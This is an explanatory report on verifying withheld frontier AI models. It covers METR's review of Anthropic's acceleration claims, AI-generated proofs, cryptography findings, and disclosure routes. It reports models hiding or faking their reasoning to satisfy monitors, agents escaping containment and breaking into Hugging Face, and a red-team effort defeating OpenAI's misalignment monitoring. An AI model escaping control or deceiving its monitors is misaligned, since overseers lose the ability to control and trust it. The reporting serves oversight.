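Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. In the public risk report, the company acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the internal version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR made its own calculation for one leading indicator from the internal figures and got 1.97.

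The public sentence was not false, and it has some support from Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high. But a reader could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These views are consistent because a warning threshold is only useful if a company reaches it before the danger is high. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. She interpreted the acceleration assessment and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had now crossed the threshold.

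METR could not make Anthropic accept any of this. Five days later, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models. METR's review may have influenced that decision, though Anthropic also had its own data and lawyers.

An earlier disagreement is better documented. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion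 based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic was due to revise its report after seeing METR's criticism. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes, so readers could see what METR had objected to in the first version. This was a modest consequence, but it gave Anthropic a reason to correct its work.

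### Who could redact what

Anthropic invited METR to carry out the acceleration assessment and did not pay for it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so displeasing one company probably would not have threatened its finances.

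The terms differed between the three documents.

| | Misalignment review | Acceleration assessment | Review of the acceleration claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | The internal risk report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Block publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information | Redact non-public information |
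| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR describes all those important to its conclusions |

The power to block publication was the most worrying of these terms, though Anthropic did not use it. If it had, the public might never have learned that METR called the report inadequate. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they had made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and changed no conclusions, and that they expected different terms in future.

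For the acceleration assessment, METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes this disclosure in its opening paragraph and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Still, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

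Redaction on this scale is avoidable. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. But that project was about misalignment, and a company's methods for speeding up its own research are a much more valuable secret.

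Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing a detailed account of how to speed up research would work against the industry-wide slowdown that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in September. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody outside the company can tell which passages it would have released if it had no competitors. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the findings.

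METR could help by stating whether it considers each redaction justified. Almost no outsider except an evaluator that has read the missing passages could give an informed opinion on this. METR has not always done so. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with the February report, states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

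Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

Cotra (2026) had taken a stricter view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity in September. She argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views instead of relying on the investigators' judgement. Publication would also let competitors copy safety methods that work and let the public see which evaluators are good. She thought METR had come close to this standard with its August investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, writing that a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could. The November assessment does not meet this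 standard, because even a careful reader cannot interpret it about as well as the investigators can.

### Employee-like access

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes at length from Amodei's September essay, in which he made a broader promise. He proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other companies.

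On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving such access and that METR would publish its risk assessment results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had six people, who were given company equipment and workspace. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

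METR has the access, but by early December it had had it for less than two months, which is too short to show that the access will last. The misalignment review did not benefit from it because METR had agreed to that work under the older terms. The acceleration assessment had begun a month before Amodei's essay. METR's publication list up to 5 November includes risk reviews and tests of models and monitoring systems, but no report devoted to whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Checking this was the first job Amodei listed.

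OpenAI has given METR access for shorter projects. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour. METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. A three-week project is too short to show whether the company fixes those weaknesses or introduces new ones.

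Secrets can also leak through evaluators with this much access. In two security incidents that METR disclosed in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Developers have some reason for caution about what evaluators may take away with them, but the six people at Anthropic use the company's own equipment.

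### Comparison with a financial audit

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has public authority, while Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. A company's auditor is a closer match, since it is also a private body that examines confidential records and publishes an opinion.

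| | Audit of a listed American company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The company must have its annual accounts audited | None; Anthropic invited METR |
| Access | The auditor can insist on the records it needs, or refuse to approve the accounts | METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it |
| Published opinion | The auditor's opinion appears with the accounts, in a standard form | METR publishes its conclusions, but Anthropic can redact the evidence |
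| Liability | Regulators can punish a careless auditor, and investors can sue | Mainly damage to METR's reputation |

The lack of a legal duty matters most for developers that are less willing than Anthropic to be reviewed. A company that fears a bad review can choose not to invite one, and readers then know less about it than about a company whose weaknesses METR has described. Anthropic could end the arrangement too, although it would have to explain why after promising it publicly.

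Unlike an auditor, METR does not take a fee from the company it reviews, but Gyges doubts that this is enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. The criticism about ties is fair, but barring everyone with such ties would exclude a large share of the people who understand these models well enough to review them. A rule that individual reviewers must not have close friends or partners at the company would be easier to meet.

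Financial auditors don't publish most of their evidence either. Investors accept this because accounting standards define what an auditor must check and what a clean opinion means. Cotra argues that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. She says companies' claims are too vague to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. She thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. If she is right, redaction weakens an AI review more than confidentiality weakens an audit, because readers who can't see the evidence have no shared standard to rely on.

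### Taking the missing evidence on trust

METR's most useful findings for the public are probably about the risk report itself. METR compared what the internal and public versions said about monitoring and acceleration, and found the public version more reassuring on both. Only a reader with access to both versions could have discovered this. The finding also gives people a reason to be wary of the redacted parts of other companies' reports, where nobody has made the comparison.

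The prospect of an outside reader can also improve the evidence. Of the four break-ins by its models, Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. For this to happen, METR only had to ask for the transcripts, or at least be ready to receive them.

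METR's conclusions deserve different amounts of trust. The estimate of 1.9 comes with a published range and a known index, so other researchers can dispute it. The criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is credible because Anthropic could have suppressed it and had no obvious reason to welcome it. The finding that progress has doubled in speed calls for more caution, because a company about to sell shares may be glad for investors to hear it. That doesn't make it wrong, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it saw the data.

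The view that nothing prevents further acceleration requires the most trust from readers, because it depends on a redacted analysis of evidence that experts can interpret in several ways. The main concern is misjudgment rather than dishonesty, since honest people can misread ambiguous data. Readers would have better grounds for relying on that view if a second team that METR had not briefed studied the same evidence and published its own conclusion.

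## Mathematical proofs and code-breaking: results from models no outsider can run

Readers of METR's November assessment had to trust people who had seen Anthropic's redacted data. Mathematicians can check a proof without that kind of trust because the whole argument is on the page. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems, and any mathematician could start checking them for mistakes. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Outsiders couldn't check this claim because the companies didn't name the algorithms or disclose the methods.

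### Checking a proof without the model

A proof is a series of steps from accepted facts to a new statement, each following logically from earlier ones. The validity of the steps doesn't depend on whether a student or a machine found them. But a long proof can take experts months to read, and OpenAI posted hundreds at once.

Software can do much of this reading. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a statement and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

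Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. The post gives a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers solve aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, however, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the line is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A subtler mistake could produce a statement that is provable but much weaker than the theorem in the paper.

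Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the same paper.

Checking a proof also means running its code, so a mathematician without a large computer may need the company's hardware even when the check doesn't require its model. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic he could not vouch for the work until he had seen it run. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

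One of OpenAI's most important results is also one of the easiest to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The statement of this theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language, is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A specialist can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof, instead of reading 199 pages. Someone has already published a replication of the computer check.

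### Who did the checking

Less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a single sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also repaired 14 other papers, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research at this level.

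OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

Nobody was in charge of checking the rest. OpenAI supplied the Lean code, and outside mathematicians looked at whatever interested them. In mid-November, five weeks after the release, Xena's author wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet done all the tests needed to rely on the code, although he had no reason to think any would fail. The three withdrawals out of 722 therefore reflect only the serious errors found by then and don't establish an error rate.

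### What the papers leave out

A week before the release, a group of nine prominent mathematicians and physicists had recommended what AI companies should publish alongside such results. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) began after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board and they decided to set up an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, first recommends that companies stop testing advanced problems on closed models. Its other recommendations are for companies that continue to do so.

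| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI published in October |
|---|---|
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten results |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | The total it attempted, about 4,000 |
| Computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Lean code for about 45 per cent of papers |

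OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on this advice, and it answered at least one question it had not answered before. When OpenAI published ten earlier proofs in August, which it said cost under $2,000 each, Willison noted that it did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. OpenAI gave a total in October. But AGMAI has no decision-making power at any company, and a company that ignores its advice risks only criticism.

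The extent of human help is hard to judge from ten prompts. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but a prompt can be a bare question or include a hint from someone who knows the field. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI disclosed more human involvement in its work on an earlier set of problems, which outsiders had chosen. Staff sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, asked the model to expand proofs after experts commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. The October results may well have needed less help, and publishing the other prompts would let outsiders check.

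The cost figures also cover only successful attempts. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly into $100 to $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems with a published result.

Those 372 are about 9 per cent of the problems the model attempted. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of them, or about 6 per cent of the total. Leech and colleagues note that its success rate in an earlier announcement was 45 per cent. The October problems may have been harder, or the model may have had less time for each.

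The model's behaviour on the other 3,600 or so problems matters to anyone who might later use it. It may have reported that it was stuck, or it may have produced confident proofs that were wrong, and readers can't distinguish the two from a count of attempts. A mathematician could work happily with a model that solves one problem in ten and gives up on the rest, but if it produces plausible false proofs for the other nine, she has to do a great deal of checking to find each success.

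One remedy is to fix the list of problems in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems for AI systems to prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected the problems, which already have Lean statements. The list removes doubts about selection and about what each statement means. But if a developer tests its own withheld model, outsiders still have to trust its account of the budget and the number of attempts.

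### Who confirmed the cryptography findings

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, explained two attacks in detail, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so publication put nobody at risk.

The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. The two companies said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

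Officials announced the discoveries first. On 2 December, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, said American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed the discovery, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

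| Who | What they confirmed | How they know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company found weaknesses separately, and the US government's post-quantum standards are not affected | Their own research |
| Three US federal bodies | The discoveries affect some cryptography in current use | Reports from the companies |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | The discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use | A briefing from the US |

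The British agency learned of the discovery from the Americans, who learned of it from the companies, so these are not three independent checks. The NSA employs expert code-breakers and would be unlikely to issue a national warning without examining the mathematics, but the public has not seen how either agency reached its view. If the two companies had found the same flaw separately, that would also be good evidence that the flaw is real, but they did not say whether it was the same one.

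In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while the joint notice from the three bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true if an attack is possible but takes substantial resources. An intelligence service might then spend months on one valuable key, while few other people would be in danger.

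### What a bank can do with the warning

A bank outside this circle can follow the general advice to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The bank can list where it uses the older algorithms, start with data that must stay secret for many years, and ask its suppliers when they will switch. It can use the companies' own deadline as a guide. Both brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

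This advice is sound even for a reader who doubts the announcement. Banks and software makers would have had to replace the older algorithms anyway because of quantum computers, so they will have done necessary work early if the weaknesses turn out to be minor.

The bank can't tell what to replace first, because the details kept from attackers are also kept from defenders. It may protect some connections with RSA, a widely used older algorithm, and others with elliptic curves, and it doesn't know whether the weakness affects one, both or neither. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026) relays a newspaper report that one common form of RSA is safe, but neither company has said so publicly. Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic curves, and its users don't know whether those are affected either. A software maker can't tell its customers whether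 longer keys would protect them in the meantime.

### How a challenge test would work

According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a full attack is extremely easy to verify, because the researchers can share their code and let anyone check that it recovers keys and signs real messages. A company that wants to keep its code secret could return only the recovered keys and signed messages, so that a tester could confirm the attack works without learning how.

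Take digital signatures. A bank signs its app updates with a secret key, and customers' phones check the signature with a matching public key. Anyone who could work out the secret key from the public one could send out a false update. The test would go like this:

1. The tester creates 20 new pairs of keys on a computer with no network connection and gives the company only the public keys.
2. The tester chooses a random message for each key and asks for valid signatures within a week.
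3. The company returns the signatures, or the secret keys themselves.
4. The tester checks them with ordinary software, which takes less than a second.

The keys have to be new because the company could have stolen old ones. The tester has to choose the messages because, with some schemes, a forger can easily make a valid signature for a meaningless string of characters. A secret key for elliptic curves is typically 256 bits long, so a random guess has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right, and luck is not a realistic explanation for success.

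Success would show that the company can break this algorithm at this key length within a week, without revealing the method. This would prove much more than a hash commitment, which shows only that a document existed by a certain date. But it wouldn't show how much of the work the model did, since the company's own cryptographers could have helped.

The test works only for attacks that somebody can carry out. Suppose a discovery reduces the work of breaking a key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 270 million times less. This is a serious weakness, but a computer doing a billion billion steps per second would still need around 40,000 years to break the key. The company would fail the test even though its finding was real. The tester could use much shorter keys and see whether the company beats the best published attack, but would then have to judge whether the advantage holds for full-length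 keys. Otherwise experts would need to read the proof, and they would learn the method. The December findings may be of this kind, since the companies say there is no immediate threat.

### Why the test could not be public

A public test would reveal which algorithm is weak, because every key belongs to a particular algorithm. If a professor posts 20 elliptic-curve public keys and the company publishes the matching private keys, everyone learns that elliptic-curve cryptography is broken. Posting keys for ten different algorithms wouldn't hide the weakness, since the company's answers would show which ones it could break.

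Just knowing that a particular algorithm has a flaw would help an attacker. Searching many algorithms for an unknown flaw takes a lot of labor and computing power and may find nothing, whereas a team that knows which one is flawed can put all its resources there. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do such research.

A zero-knowledge proof offers a partial way around this. With one, a company could in principle show that it had recovered at least one of ten secret keys without revealing which. The proof could not rely on the weak algorithm itself, and the public would still have to trust that whoever created the keys had not given them to the company. Banks also would not learn which algorithm to replace.

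So a trusted body would have to run the test in private. It could publish the date, the number of keys and whether the company passed, but name the algorithm only to the people who maintain the affected systems. The NSA has the skills but also a conflict of interest, because it protects American networks but also collects foreign intelligence, and it can use weaknesses that others don't know about to collect it. A bank in Brazil would have more reason to believe a result from testers in several countries, though each extra tester could leak the name of the algorithm.

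### Abilities, limits and safety

Outputs can prove that a model can do something, but not that it can't. The zeta function result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. Someone who had seen only what the model could do in three hours might have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem. Likewise, the lack of a published result for about 3,600 problems doesn't show that the model can't solve them.

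Outside access to the model matters more in cryptography, where the reassuring claims are negative. The companies said that their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards. This is a narrower claim than saying that their models could not break those standards, and forged signatures for an older algorithm would support neither claim. If a tester supplied post-quantum keys and the company returned nothing, the model might be incapable of the attack, or the company might not have tried hard or might be hiding a success. To distinguish these explanations, testers would need to run the model themselves with plenty of time and computing power. Even then, they could say only that they had not found the ability.

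Outsiders can learn even less about safety from a model's outputs. A correct proof reads the same whether the model stayed within its limits or broke out of its test environment while writing it. Anthropic and OpenAI also said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were adding safeguards to the models their own staff use. A model passing a challenge test would not confirm any of these claims.

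## What staff, investors, courts and legislators can bring out

People who work with a withheld model may know whether it is safe, which is hard to judge from its outputs. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy human monitors.

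Mills named none of the sources. Two dozen is a lot for a news story but a small share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The story doesn't give a number for "many", identify the models the sources meant or say how often the tests went wrong.

Neither company's quoted reply disputed the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it was responsible for its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

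### Should the strongest models stay inside?

The sources described a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. Some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic already had an internal-only model, called "Model 2" in its August risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release.

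If a company keeps a model internal, attackers can't use it and competitors can't train their own models on its answers. The company can still sell what the model produces, as Anthropic does when it scans customers' code with Mythos 5.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from around June 2026, argues against long delays before public release. A company uses its newest model to help build the next one, so a model with bad aims could pass them on to its successor. A safety check before public release would then come too late, because the successor might be able to fake good behaviour and its usefulness would put the company under pressure to release it. A widening gap between internal and public models also leaves society less able to understand and react to the technology, concentrates power in a few companies, and leaves outside safety researchers with weaker tools. The essay estimates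 that giving only selected partners access to a model misses most of the benefits of a public release.

A legislator writing an AI bill in December could try the public models, but the bill would also have to cover models that only company staff had seen. Published test scores would help, though they would probably be less persuasive than using the model.

The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public release lets rivals speed up their own research. It also judged that models at the level of Mythos posed little risk of global catastrophe, but the models in the November report are stronger. Releasing a model that its developer can't control would add to the danger without making the company's own use any safer. The essay's recommendation still holds up well, because it says companies should not delay release unless they also slow development and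 internal use. Unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, so withholding them had not kept them contained.

Anthropic has since taken a small step of this kind. It will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving future models, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic describes the wait as experimental and decides which models it applies to.

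### Four routes to the information

Apart from leaks to the press, information about a withheld model can come out through employees, securities filings, lawsuits and legislative inquiries.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can produce | How long it takes | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mainly safety staff, under California's SB 53 | Warnings and evidence for officials | Days to reach an official; the public may wait a year for a summary | Anything the employee hasn't seen |
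| Investors | Buyers of the company's shares, and the securities regulator | Statements about risk that carry legal liability | At each filing; lawsuits usually take years | Dangers that don't affect the value of the shares |
| Courts | Plaintiffs with a valid claim | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Months at best | Privileged material; much of the rest may stay confidential |
| Legislators | Any member can ask, but only a committee can compel | Documents, testimony and comparisons between companies | Weeks for a letter, much longer for a disputed subpoena | Companies outside the country, in most cases |

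### Staff: protection for some disclosures

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A developer may not punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

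An engineer who uses Model 2 to write code and notices it evading a monitor may fall outside this definition. California's general whistleblower law covers her if she reports a suspected violation to the government, but running a model that is hard to control may not be illegal. Neither law lists journalists among the people an employee may tell, so Mills's sources probably could not have relied on either law.

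The public learns little directly from employee disclosures. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report on them, but only in combined, anonymous form. An official who receives a warning can act sooner, and Rob Bonta, the current attorney general, showed he is willing to act when he sued OpenAI in November.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports to members of Congress, and prevent companies from making staff sign these rights away.

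Confidentiality agreements still apply to disclosures that no law protects. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it. Even a narrower agreement can keep people quiet, because an employee has to judge whether the law protects a disclosure before making it, and may lose her job if she is wrong. Anthropic (2026) publishes a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety policy, but an internal report doesn't inform anyone outside the company.

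In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied being the source of a press leak and said they believed their work with outside organisations had stayed within their jobs, under rules the company was still developing. One of them said they had been fired "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI" (quoted in Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

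The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, they affect other staff. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess where the limit was. They asked the company to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Evaluators rely on contact with employees, and SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures doesn't include private evaluators either.

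Staff can speak more freely about the industry in general. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement contains no facts about any particular withheld model.

### Investors: what Anthropic told the stock market

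Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's S-1 disclosed something the company had not announced elsewhere, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compared three versions of the passage about AI-accelerated research.

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".
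- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. This version also said that Anthropic might "imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

The policy defines this threshold as progress at twice the baseline rate. The company can "observe or expect" the doubling, and it must be plausible that AI's contribution to research accounts for much of it. Anthropic relied on expectation. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's overall direction.

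The filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them. Zinner concludes that readers know the decision but can't assess the basis for it.

The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a company's registration statement. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The main pressure for accuracy comes from liability. People who bought the shares can sue for their losses if the registration statement contains a materially false statement or is misleading because it leaves out a fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

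Suppose Anthropic had forecast that its next model would triple the pace of research and pose serious control problems, but its filing had led investors to expect an orderly doubling. If the shares fell when the forecast became public, people who had bought them could argue that the company had left out a material fact. Anthropic could reply that its filing gave an honest opinion about the future. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

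Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Buyers in the offering could in theory claim up to the price they paid, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to check a filing's statements about risk.

Companies have a reason to describe risks vaguely in their S-1 filings, because a general warning protects them in court without telling a reader much about their models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned such risks only briefly and played down the danger.

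Investors have little power to demand more information. The founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust generally chooses a majority of the board. Under federal law, shareholders who sue normally cannot demand documents until a judge allows the case to proceed. But employees who think a filing is misleading, including those who don't work on safety, can report it to the SEC, whose rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them.

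### Courts: the suit to stop frontier development

Two days after the amended filing, four non-profits (Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, and they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include self-improving AI and the development of superintelligence.

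In Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs have so far mainly assembled information that was already public. The opening pages rely on news reports and the companies' own words. They cite Anthropic's amended S-1 for the statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also allege that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped in July and broke into an outside platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this for days.

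The plaintiffs could get more through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. They could ask for logs of the July escape, internal risk assessments, and messages about whether to release a model. They could also question executives and engineers under oath. For example, if OpenAI told the public that it had contained its agents quickly, its logs and the testimony of the engineer on duty could show whether that was true.

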